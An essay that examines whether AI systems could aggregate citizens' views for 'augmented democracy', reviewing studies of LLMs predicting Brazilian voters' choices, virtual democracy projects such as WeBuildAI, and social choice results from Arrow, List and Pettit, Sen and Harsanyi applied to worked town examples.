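*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 volunteers among 67 proposals. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then had the models predict the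 choices of each person in the other half from a short description, with details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, and two others about 69 percent. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always pick proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme over one from outside it, every model predicted at least 80 percent of the choices correctly, and the bundle rule 71 percent. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule doesn't apply. So people's preferences have some structure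 that can't be inferred from a party label, and a model can recover part of it.

Gudiño and colleagues also used small samples of their 267 volunteers to estimate what the whole group wanted. They measured a proposal's popularity by the share of its pairings that it won. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in popularity across the full group. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians.

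A doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports the same figures. Its first chapter is based on the 2024 article and uses the same participants, so it does not independently confirm them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

These results also don't directly test Wolfram's proposal, because the models had seen no essay or earlier choice by the people whose answers they predicted. Two left-wing women of the same age and education in the same city would have received identical predictions. The 70 to 77 percent therefore measures how well a demographic profile predicts someone's answers. An aggregator that had each person's essay would have more information, and when Gudiño and colleagues included some of each participant's own choices, their estimates for the group improved further. But Gudiño-Rosero also reports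 that the models' answers sometimes depended on which proposal came first. In some cases, models gave the same answer in both orders less than 70 percent of the time.

### What 75 percent accuracy means

Few people would knowingly let a model answer for them if it had only a 75 percent chance of predicting each of their yes/no answers correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get 15 of 20 decisions right on average. The chance that it would get all 20 right is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 percent, and about one citizen in ten would find eight or more answers wrong.

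For a whole population, the same model can be accurate enough to identify the majority. If 6,000 of 10,000 citizens favour a tram, it will misclassify about 1,500 supporters as opponents and 1,000 opponents as supporters, giving a smaller majority of 5,500 in favour. In general, if a share s of citizens is in favour, the model's count will put the share at 0.25 + 0.5s on average, which is above one half whenever s is. Chance matters more in close votes. With 5,100 real supporters, the model would count 5,050 on average, and about one time in eight its count would not show a majority in favour.

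This works because the model is equally likely to misread a supporter and an opponent, but there is evidence that real models make more errors for some groups than others. Gudiño and colleagues found that all six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people more accurately than others. They retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing, so the larger number of liberals in the data doesn't explain the gap. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins based on extensive data about each individual. These were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance. The two studies agree about education but not about politics, so which political group the models predict best may depend on the country, the model or the questions.

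A modest difference in a model's accuracy between groups is enough to change a result. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 citizens, 480 liberals support a measure and 520 conservatives oppose it. If the model reads liberals correctly 80 percent of the time and conservatives 70 percent, its overall accuracy is about 75 percent. It will count 384 liberals and 156 conservatives in favour, a total of 540, and the measure will pass even though most citizens oppose it. With a million citizens split the same way and the same error rates, the wrong result would be more certain.

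Officials could correct the total by asking a random sample of citizens directly. If the sample shows that the model recognises 80 percent of supporters and 70 percent of opponents, a reported share of 54 percent implies real support of

(0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48

This corrects the count but not any individual's answer. Error rates may also differ between questions, so officials would have to repeat the check for each one, with a sample large enough to serve as a fairly good opinion poll by itself.

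Summaries of groups may have a similar lean. In a later chapter, Gudiño-Rosero describes AI agents that were based on the records of Swiss members of parliament and deliberated to produce a statement for each party. The statements often covered more of the range of views within a party than its official communications did, but mostly for left-wing and centrist parties.

### Virtual democracy before language models

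Researchers used learned models to vote on people's behalf several years before they used large language models for it. In virtual democracy, a program learns a model of each person's preferences and combines the models' predictions when a decision comes up. One motive is that people rarely vote on everything themselves. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) cites a vote in Madrid on renovating a major square, in which 8 percent of eligible residents took part. It proposes "voting avatars" that would debate and vote for each citizen.

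The largest application concerned self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should spare. The method learns a weighted scoring formula for each person, averages everyone's weights into one model, and uses that model to decide new cases. The paper also proves that, for this type of model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under almost any common voting rule. This avoids an argument about which rule to use, but the averaging has merged everyone's views before any rule is applied.

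*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) questions whether such averaging is fair and has separate models vote instead. But each of the 1.3 million Moral Machine participants had compared only 13 pairs, too few to model one person accurately, so the researchers built models of countries and had those vote.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman and colleagues, 2020) applied a related idea to programmes that match kidney patients with compatible donors. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the work, 289 people recruited online compared eight simplified types of patient. A program turned their choices into weights, which break ties between plans that would treat equally many patients. The method does not use a separate model of each person to cast votes. Noothigattu and colleagues object to how the weights are used.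 If people favour a younger patient over an older one 90 percent of the time, treating the younger one is not necessarily nine times as valuable, because people can choose one option very often even when they see only a small difference.

### WeBuildAI, where participants approved their own models

A project on food donations came closer to what Wolfram's proposal would need, because participants built and tested the models that represented them. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20 percent of recipients received 70 percent of donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas.

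The project began with 23 participants (donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff), and 15 completed every stage over a year. The researchers selected eight factors, most of which people connected with the charity had named in an earlier study. They included travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation, and a program learned weights from the answers. In a later session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to the factors. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their learned models.

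Lee and colleagues next asked each participant to choose between the learned model and the handwritten rules without knowing which was which. Participants saw graphs of the weights and reviewed every case in a fresh set of 50 where the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned models matched 83 percent of the fresh answers on average and the rules matched 78 percent. Individual results varied widely, and one volunteer's learned model matched only 56 percent of her answers, while her rules matched 80 percent.

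Some participants chose between their rules and their learned model for reasons other than accuracy. One man from a recipient organisation kept his rules, which matched 76 percent of his answers, although his learned model matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. An employee gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules but to travel time when she compared cases, and she decided that the comparisons reflected what mattered in practice. As in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets, her preference depended on how the question was asked. When a person's principles and choices conflict, a prediction can match one but not the other, and only that person can say which should represent them.

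For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives m − k points to the option in place k on a list of m options. Kahng, Lee and colleagues proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that this rule is likely to give the same result from noisy estimates of people's preferences as from their true preferences. A dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice. Participants valued the dispatcher's role because a person may know things that the eight factors leave out, such as which organisation would make pies from a load of peaches.

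Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality between recipients with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one recipient gets everything. The coefficient fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the system. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how volunteers and recipients would have responded to the new matches.

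WeBuildAI is good evidence that people without programming experience can build a formal statement they recognise as their own. But researchers helped them over several sessions of an hour or more, and the statement covered one recurring decision with eight factors. The people who ate the food did not take part. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign students to schools, argues more broadly that participation based on individual preferences can hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Someone who thinks the charity should campaign for higher wages, for example, can't express that by choosing between two food pantries. She could say so in an essay, but a model trained only on choices between pantries still couldn't use it.

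### Letting authors correct the reading

Later systems have moved towards free text. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) places its predictions in the tradition of virtual democracy, but notes that the earlier projects only chose among fixed alternatives, while its method also writes new ones. As the options become more open, it is harder to check in advance how a model will read an author, and the author's corrections are more useful.

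Besides correcting a plain-language summary, an author can check her statement against sample decisions. WeBuildAI suggests showing her decisions where two readings of her statement would lead to different choices. The citizen who wrote "Protect small shops" would see the rent subsidy and the conversion side by side, and his choice would show which reading is closer to what he meant.

An aggregator could also return a question to the author when its prediction is close to 50 percent. If its probabilities are accurate, this would spare citizens most questions and still let them decide the doubtful ones. It would not catch confident mistakes, such as a 95 percent prediction based on a misread sentence. To find those, the aggregator would also have to return a random sample of the questions it answered confidently, and officials would have to compare error rates across groups.

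## Why fuller statements still need a rule for combining them

The fourth premise is that a defensible rule exists for combining citizens' statements. To test this premise on its own, suppose every citizen writes a sincere essay and the AI understands each one exactly as its author meant it.

In the conversation at Edge, Chalmers told Wolfram that it would be "totally unworkable" to pick one citizen's whole vision of the world, so the AI would have to look for a compromise among the parts. But if it considers the parts one at a time, it may find a majority for A and a majority for "if A then B" without finding one for B.

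### Consistent citizens and contradictory majorities

An invented town of 9,000 citizens shows how this can happen. Let A be "build a tram" and B be "raise the local tax". The citizens fall into three equal groups. The payers want a tram and accept that it means a tax rise. The borrowers want a tram but think the town should take out a loan instead of raising the tax. The sceptics want neither, but agree that a tram would require a tax rise.

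| | Build a tram | If there is a tram, raise the tax | Raise the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 payers | yes | yes | yes |
| 3,000 borrowers | yes | no | no |
| 3,000 sceptics | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (6,000) | yes (6,000) | no (6,000) |

No council could carry out all three majority decisions, even though each citizen's views are consistent. The decisions conflict because a different pair of groups makes up each majority. The totals would be the same even if the borrowers explained their loan in a long computational essay with no errors in its code.

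Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote separately on the contract and the breach, each finding passes two to one and he loses. List and Pettit call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

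The two procedures can differ even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so a vote on the reasons would approve it.

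If the citizens in the town with the tram vote on two of the three questions, the answer to the third follows logically. The outcome depends on which two they vote on.

| Questions put to the vote | Outcome | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Build a tram? Does a tram require a tax rise? | tram with a tax rise | 6,000 who oppose the tax rise |
| Build a tram? Raise the tax? | tram without a tax rise | 6,000 who think a tram requires one |
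| Raise the tax? Does a tram require a tax rise? | no tram | 6,000 who want a tram |

Citizens could state in their essays which claims they regard as reasons and which as conclusions, but they may disagree about that too. A payer might start from the need for a tram and conclude that the tax must rise, while a sceptic might start from his refusal to pay more and conclude that there should be no tram. The AI would still have to decide whose order of reasoning to follow.

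### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem is about a group of at least two people who judge a set of connected propositions. The set contains at least two basic propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and "not both P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete, meaning that she accepts every proposition or its negation. They are consistent, so she never accepts both, and she also accepts every proposition in the set that follows from the ones she accepts. List and Pettit set three conditions for a rule that combines everyone's judgements into one collective set:

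- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which person holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the collective answer on a proposition depends only on people's answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule meeting these three conditions always returns a collective set that is complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

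The tram example shows why. Let P be "build a tram" and Q be "do not raise the tax". "Not both" is then Chalmers's conditional, that a tram requires a tax rise. Each of the three propositions has 6,000 supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule's decision on a proposition can depend only on its number of supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent, and so is rejecting all three, because rejecting "not both" means accepting both P and Q. This is true whatever share of citizens must support a proposition for the rule to accept it.

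List and Pettit describe several ways out, each of which requires giving something up. Discussion might align citizens' views enough to make majority voting consistent. It is consistent if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The group could also give one person or panel the authority to resolve contradictions, or accept only propositions supported by very large majorities. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For three propositions that is more than two thirds, so the town with the tram would decide nothing. For twenty it is more than 95 percent.

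The remaining option is to drop systematicity and let some propositions take priority over others, as a court does when it votes only on the contract and the breach. List and Pettit regard systematicity as their most controversial condition, and an AI that considers all issues together has little reason to follow it. But someone then has to choose the priorities, and in the tram example that choice determines the policy.

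### Majority cycles

The AI could avoid separate propositions by comparing whole packages. The rankings below fit what each group in the town has already said:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 payers | tram with tax | tram with loan | no tram |
| 3,000 borrowers | tram with loan | no tram | tram with tax |
| 3,000 sceptics | no tram | tram with tax | tram with loan |

The payers and sceptics prefer a tax to a loan, so the tram with tax beats the tram with loan by 6,000 to 3,000. The tram with loan beats having no tram by the same margin, but having no tram beats the tram with tax. The majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The council can make any package win by choosing the order of votes. If it first compares the tax with the loan, the tax wins and then loses to having no tram. If it first compares the loan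 with having no tram, the loan wins and then loses to the tax.

Majority rule does not always produce cycles. Suppose citizens are deciding only how many trams should run each hour, and each likes a timetable less the further it is from her ideal number. If the number of citizens is odd, the median citizen's ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote. But Sen (1999) warns in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each cares only about her own slice. Much of a town budget is a division of this kind.

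The AI could also draw lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining people's judgements of AI systems, describes "maximal lotteries", which assign a probability to each option so that no other lottery does better on average in majority comparisons. For the tram, each package would have a one-in-three chance. This treats the groups evenly, but citizens who wrote long essays about transport might be surprised if the town decided by chance.

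### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends far beyond majority voting. He considered social welfare functions that work from each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed. As set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), his conditions are these:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
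2. Social ordering: the result always ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

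According to the theorem, no social welfare function meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people.

The conditions clash because together they concentrate power in ever smaller groups. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. Suppose we split any decisive group into two parts. The rule must handle all possible rankings, including the case where one part ranks the packages like the payers, the other part ranks them like the borrowers, and everyone outside the group ranks them like the sceptics.

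The whole decisive group prefers the tram with loan to no tram, so society does too. Only the payers prefer the tram with tax to no tram. If society agrees with them, they have prevailed against everyone else. Otherwise, society ranks no tram at least as high as the tram with tax. It must then rank the tram with loan above the tram with tax, since cycles are impossible. Only the borrowers want that, so they have prevailed against everyone else.

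Either way, one part of the group has won on one pair of packages. By independence, it wins on that pair whenever people rank those two packages the same way, whatever they think of the third. The Pareto condition and the ban on cycles extend its power to every other pair, so this smaller group is also decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator.

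The physicist Frank Wilczek joked in the conversation with Wolfram that the positive result of Arrow's theorem is that only a dictator can enforce a consistent code. That holds only for rules that meet all of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda count, which WeBuildAI used for food donations, always returns a ranking and has no dictator, but it violates independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With three points for first place and none for last, B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, A wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

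An AI can also apply such a rule without anyone having chosen it. Developers often show people pairs of answers from a language model and fit a score that predicts which answer people prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that with complete data and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. In practice, one formula has to score all answers, including new ones. It can then rank one answer above another even though everyone consulted prefers the other, which violates even the Pareto condition. Asking an AI to "find the best policy" therefore wouldn't avoid the choice of a rule.

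### Information that Arrow excluded

Wilczek's joke also leaves out the assumption most relevant to essays, that the rule receives only rankings. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen centred his analysis on this assumption. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) explains that conditions on a rule also restrict the information it may use. If the collective result must stay the same whenever the rankings do, the rule cannot use anything else about people's lives.

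Majority rule takes no direct account of voters' wealth or how strongly they feel, as Sen points out in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*. Suppose two citizens vote to take $100 from a third and share it. The rankings are the same whether the third citizen is a millionaire or has nothing else to live on, but an essay could make clear which is true.

Asking each person for a single choice can also hide how divided people are. Halpern and colleagues note that if people split evenly between two options, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong and opposite preferences.

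Sen therefore replaced rankings with utilities, which here measure people's well-being. Suppose Ann's well-being is 100 under plan P and 0 under plan Q, while Ben's and Cy's are each 0 under P and 40 under Q. The sum is 100 for P and 80 for Q, but adding makes sense only if one point represents the same amount of well-being for all three people.

Economists describe the available information by identifying which changes to the numbers preserve it. A rule must give the same result after any such change, or the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In the table, u is a person's utility.

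| What one can compare | Changes that make no difference | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking only | any increasing function of u, a different one for each person | none that meets Arrow's conditions |
| The size of each person's own gains | a + bu, with b positive and a and b different for each person | none that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Gains between people | a + bu, with a different a for each person but the same positive b | sums |
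| Levels between people | any increasing function of u, the same one for everyone | the worst off, the median |
| Ratios from each person's own meaningful zero | bu, with u and b positive and a different b for each person | products |

#### No comparison between people

Numbers alone don't help if each person's utilities mean something only in relation to one another. Ann could then report 50 and 0 instead of 100 and 0, just as one can report a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The sums would be 50 for P and 80 for Q, so the winner would change although Ann's preferences hadn't. A rule that has to ignore such changes of scale can't add people's utilities. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds in this case. If the AI had to meet Arrow's other conditions, a million precise essays, each with its own private scale, would therefore be no more useful to it than rankings.

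#### Comparable gains

The AI can add up people's well-being under each plan if it can compare one person's gain with another's. It doesn't need to determine who is better off overall. If Ann's well-being were 1,000 points higher under both plans, both sums would rise by 1,000 and P's would still be 20 points higher.

The comparison need not be exact, either. Sen gives the example of Emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans, even if nobody can measure their feelings precisely. In Ann's case, P has the larger sum whenever one of her points is worth more than 0.8 of one of Ben's or Cy's. An estimate of 0.9 to 1.1 is therefore precise enough for the AI to choose P, but an estimate of 0.5 to 2 is not, because it includes values on both sides of 0.8.

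#### Comparable levels

Suppose instead that the AI can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. It can still rank plans by the position of the worst-off person. Under P, Ben and Cy are at 0, and under Q, Ann is at 0, so the plans tie. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) defines the leximin rule, which breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off person under each plan. That person is at 0 under P and 40 under Q, so Q wins.

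This result holds under any change that preserves the order of all the levels. If we replace every number with its square root, leximin still chooses Q. But the sums become 10 for P and about 12.6 for Q, so adding now chooses Q instead of P, which shows that adding requires more information than how the levels compare.

Median grades work in a similar way. If an odd number of citizens grade each plan from "terrible" to "excellent" and the plan with the highest middle grade wins, the rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if people may set very different standards for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. Words such as "vital" in an essay would raise the same problem.

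Level comparisons prevent any named person from being a dictator, but they can give all the power to whoever holds a particular rank, such as the worst-off person. Blackorby and Bossert call rules that do this "positional dictatorships."

#### A meaningful zero

Multiplying people's utilities requires a meaningful zero for each person, such as having nothing of value, and works only if everyone's utility is above it. Halpern and colleagues compare a case where everyone has a utility of 2 with one where half the people have 3 and half have 1. With two people, the utilities in both cases add up to 4, but the products are 4 and 3, so multiplying favours equality.

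Doubling the first person's numbers gives products of 8 and 6, which leaves the equal case ahead, so the AI doesn't need to compare the two people's units. But adding 10 to the second person's numbers instead gives 24 and 33, and the unequal case wins. The result therefore depends on where zero is set. A natural choice for a council would be the present state of affairs, but then anyone who loses from a plan has a negative number. Since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, a plan that harms both people would get a positive product.

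An AI with full information about both gains and levels could use either sums or leximin. These rules disagree about Ann, Ben and Cy, so choosing between them would still be an ethical decision. Roberts (2006) adds that even when both gains and levels are comparable, the rules this approach allows cannot take into account a range of distributional issues.

### How rescaling changes the winner

In practice, the AI would receive scores that people had written in their essays, and it would have to decide how to put them on a common scale. It might take them as they stand. Ann then determines the result, and P wins by 100 to 80. But she may simply like large numbers, even if she has no intention of exaggerating. The AI might therefore rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst plan gets 0 and best plan gets 1:

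| | P, raw | Q, raw | P, rescaled | Q, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Cy | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 100 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

Q now wins. The three citizens haven't changed their essays, and in both cases the AI has added up the scores correctly.

Rescaling gives every citizen the same range of influence, which resembles the principle of one person, one vote. When there are only two plans, it is the same as an ordinary vote, because everyone who prefers one plan gives it exactly one point. All the information about strength of preference is then lost. The essays were supposed to add that information, such as whether Ann needs P to stay alive while Ben and Cy would merely enjoy Q.

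With more than two plans, rescaling keeps some information about how strongly people prefer each plan, but the result depends on which plans are listed. Suppose the council adds plan R, which would close the hospital. Ann gives R a score of 0, while Ben and Cy each give it −360. Ben's and Cy's scores now range from −360 to 40, so on their rescaled scales P rises from 0 to 0.9 and Q stays at 1. The totals are 2.8 for P and 2 for Q. P wins again, even though R has no chance of winning and nobody's opinion of P or Q has changed. Rescaling avoids Arrow's impossibility by violating independence, which lets whoever draws up the list influence the outcome.

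Researchers often put everyone's utilities on a common scale for convenience. For example, Halpern and colleagues discuss results on how much total well-being can be lost when an AI learns only from people's comparisons, and these results assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. The assumption makes the mathematics possible, but it isn't evidence that people have equal amounts at stake.

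### Whether anyone can compare minds

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of utility between people had any scientific basis. He wrote, in a passage Sen quotes, that "no common denominator of feelings is possible". Ann can tell whether she prefers P to Q, and others can watch her choose, but on this view no observation could show that her gain is larger than Ben's. Many economists accepted the argument, and Arrow built it into his theorem.

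John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in 1955 that people make these comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's place. To compare Ann under Q with Ben under P, one imagines living in Ann's circumstances with her tastes and character instead of one's own, and then does the same for Ben. Harsanyi thought that people who knew enough about Ann and Ben, and about the psychological laws that govern satisfaction, would reach the same answer, so disagreement would be due mainly to ignorance of these facts.

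Robbins could respond that imagination isn't measurement, and that Harsanyi assumes the same psychological laws apply to everyone. But strictly refusing to compare people is hard in practice. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that people can hardly understand other minds without some comparison to their own. A doctor who treats the patient in greater pain first has to compare patients' pain. The case for rough comparisons therefore seems strong, but it doesn't support the exact common scale that a close decision would need.

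An AI might make Harsanyi's exercise more systematic, because essays contain details that scores don't. Ann may write that without P she'll lose the only clinic she can reach, while Ben and Cy write that Q would shorten their drive to work. Most readers would say Ann has more at stake, and a language model could plausibly learn to predict such judgments.

Checking those predictions would be harder than checking predictions of preferences. Budish and Kessler could compare students' numbers with their direct choices between schedules. Ann's choices can't reveal how her gain compares with Ben's, so developers would have to train and test the model on other people's judgements of who gains more. If those judgements differ, somebody must combine them, and Sen notes that this looks like a social choice problem itself.

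Taking the text at face value is also risky, because people with the same loss may describe it very differently, depending on their education, temperament or pride. Sen warns that people who suffer persistent deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible. A woman who has never had a bus service may ask only for a bench by the road. An AI that measured need by the strength of a request would give her less than someone with the same need who had learned to expect more.

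For this reason, Sen prefers to compare people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing resources, such as income, that are useful whatever a person's aims. An AI could often find such facts in essays, such as whether Ann can reach a clinic or how long Ben spends driving, and check them against other records. This avoids guessing at feelings, but someone still has to decide which facts count and how much Ann's losing access to a clinic weighs against a shorter drive for Ben.

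The AI would be more honest if it reported a range for these comparisons instead of a single number. If one of Ann's points is worth more than 0.8 of one of Ben's or Cy's under every reasonable weight, the sum favours P and the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the result. If reasonable weights fall on both sides of 0.8, rereading the essays won't settle the choice, and someone with the authority to pick the weight has to do so.

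## Total happiness, equal happiness and the worst off

An AI that could compare everyone's well-being exactly would still need a principle for trading one person's against another's. In 2023, Wolfram compared a decision that is really good for 99 percent of people and really bad for 1 percent with one that is pretty good for 60 percent and pretty bad for 40 percent. His 2018 contrast between average and minimum happiness raises the same problem.

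He considers the answer "basically just a choice". But philosophers and economists have argued for particular rules, and anyone who accepts one of their arguments must also accept results they may not like.

### A hundred citizens and three plans

Suppose a town has 100 citizens and three plans to choose from. Utility here measures how well a person's life goes, from 0 for a life with nothing good in it to 10 for a very good one, and it is comparable between people. Suppose also that each extra point is an equal benefit, however well off the person who receives it. The philosopher Derek Parfit makes the same stipulation about similar figures in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995).

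| Plan | Who gets what | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 people get 10, one gets 0 | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 60 people get 8, 40 get 4 | 640 | about 1.9 × 10<sup>78</sup> | 4 |
| Z | everyone gets 5 | 500 | about 7.9 × 10<sup>69</sup> | 5 |

Plans X and Y are versions of Wolfram's two cases, and Z treats everyone alike. An AI that adds up utilities chooses X, one that multiplies them chooses Y, and one that looks only at the worst-off citizen chooses Z.

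Multiplying has some appeal as a compromise, because doubling one person's utility raises the product as much as doubling anyone else's, so an extra point raises it more when it goes to someone who has little. But a single zero makes the product zero, even if a billion other people have 10. If the unlucky citizen in X had 1 instead of 0, the product would be 10<sup>99</sup> and X would win easily. Few people would trust a measurement of well-being to be accurate to a single point.

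### One number that decides the policy

In 1970, the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a formula that covers the sum, the product and the minimum as special cases. He devised it for incomes, but it can also take utilities:

W = (1/n) Σ u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−ε</sup> / (1 − ε)

The parameter ε, which economists call inequality aversion, sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with less. At ε = 0 the formula is the ordinary average of the utilities, which ranks the plans as the sum does. At ε = 1 it becomes the average of their logarithms, which ranks the plans as the product does. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches the one given by the minimum.

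W itself is hard to read, so economists often convert it into the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. For the town, these levels are:

| ε | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90 | 6.40 | 5 | X |
| 0.5 | 9.80 | 6.24 | 5 | X |
| 1 | 0 | 6.06 | 5 | Y |
| 2 | 0 | 5.71 | 5 | Y |
| 5 | 0 | 4.92 | 5 | Z |

The AI chooses X when ε is below about 0.98, Y when it is between about 0.98 and 4.58, and Z when it is higher. A small gain to someone at 4 counts 2<sup>ε</sup> times as much as the same gain to someone at 8. To support Z, a citizen must hold that it counts at least about 24 times as much, which is a strong view, but preferring Y to X requires a factor of only about two. If the worst-off citizen in X had 1 instead of 0, the AI would choose X until ε reached about 3.7.

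The choice of policy therefore depends on ε, which somebody has to set. A programmer who leaves it at 0 because adding is simplest has chosen X.

### The case for adding up

Wolfram's view that the rule is a matter of choice has a precedent in economics. Abram Bergson recommended that people freely choose the form of a social welfare function according to their own ethical or political values, as Harsanyi (1955) recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi tried to show that this choice is much less free than it looks. His argument starts from risky choices, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain it with almost no mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

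In a version of their explanation, the town can build a clinic, which benefits only Ann, and a library, which benefits only Ben. It could let a coin toss decide in two ways. In the "both or neither" lottery, heads brings the clinic and the library, and tails brings nothing. In the "one or the other" lottery, heads brings the clinic and tails brings the library. Under either lottery, Ann has a 50 percent chance of her clinic and Ben has a 50 percent chance of his library, so the lotteries are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben.

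Harsanyi assumes that if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. He also assumes that the overall value of a lottery is its expected value, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Let V be the overall value of an outcome, and let building nothing have value 0. Then

½ V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(clinic) + ½ V(library)

and so V(both) = V(clinic) + V(library). The value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each. Mongin (1994) states the general result as u = Σ a<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> + b, where u is overall utility, the u<sub>i</sub> are individuals' utilities, the a<sub>i</sub> are weights and b is a constant. If it makes no moral difference which person has which level of well-being, everyone gets the same weight.

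An egalitarian can reject the first assumption because Ann and Ben always get the same outcome in the "both or neither" lottery, while one of them always gets nothing in the other lottery. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept Harsanyi's principle for certain outcomes but not for risky ones.

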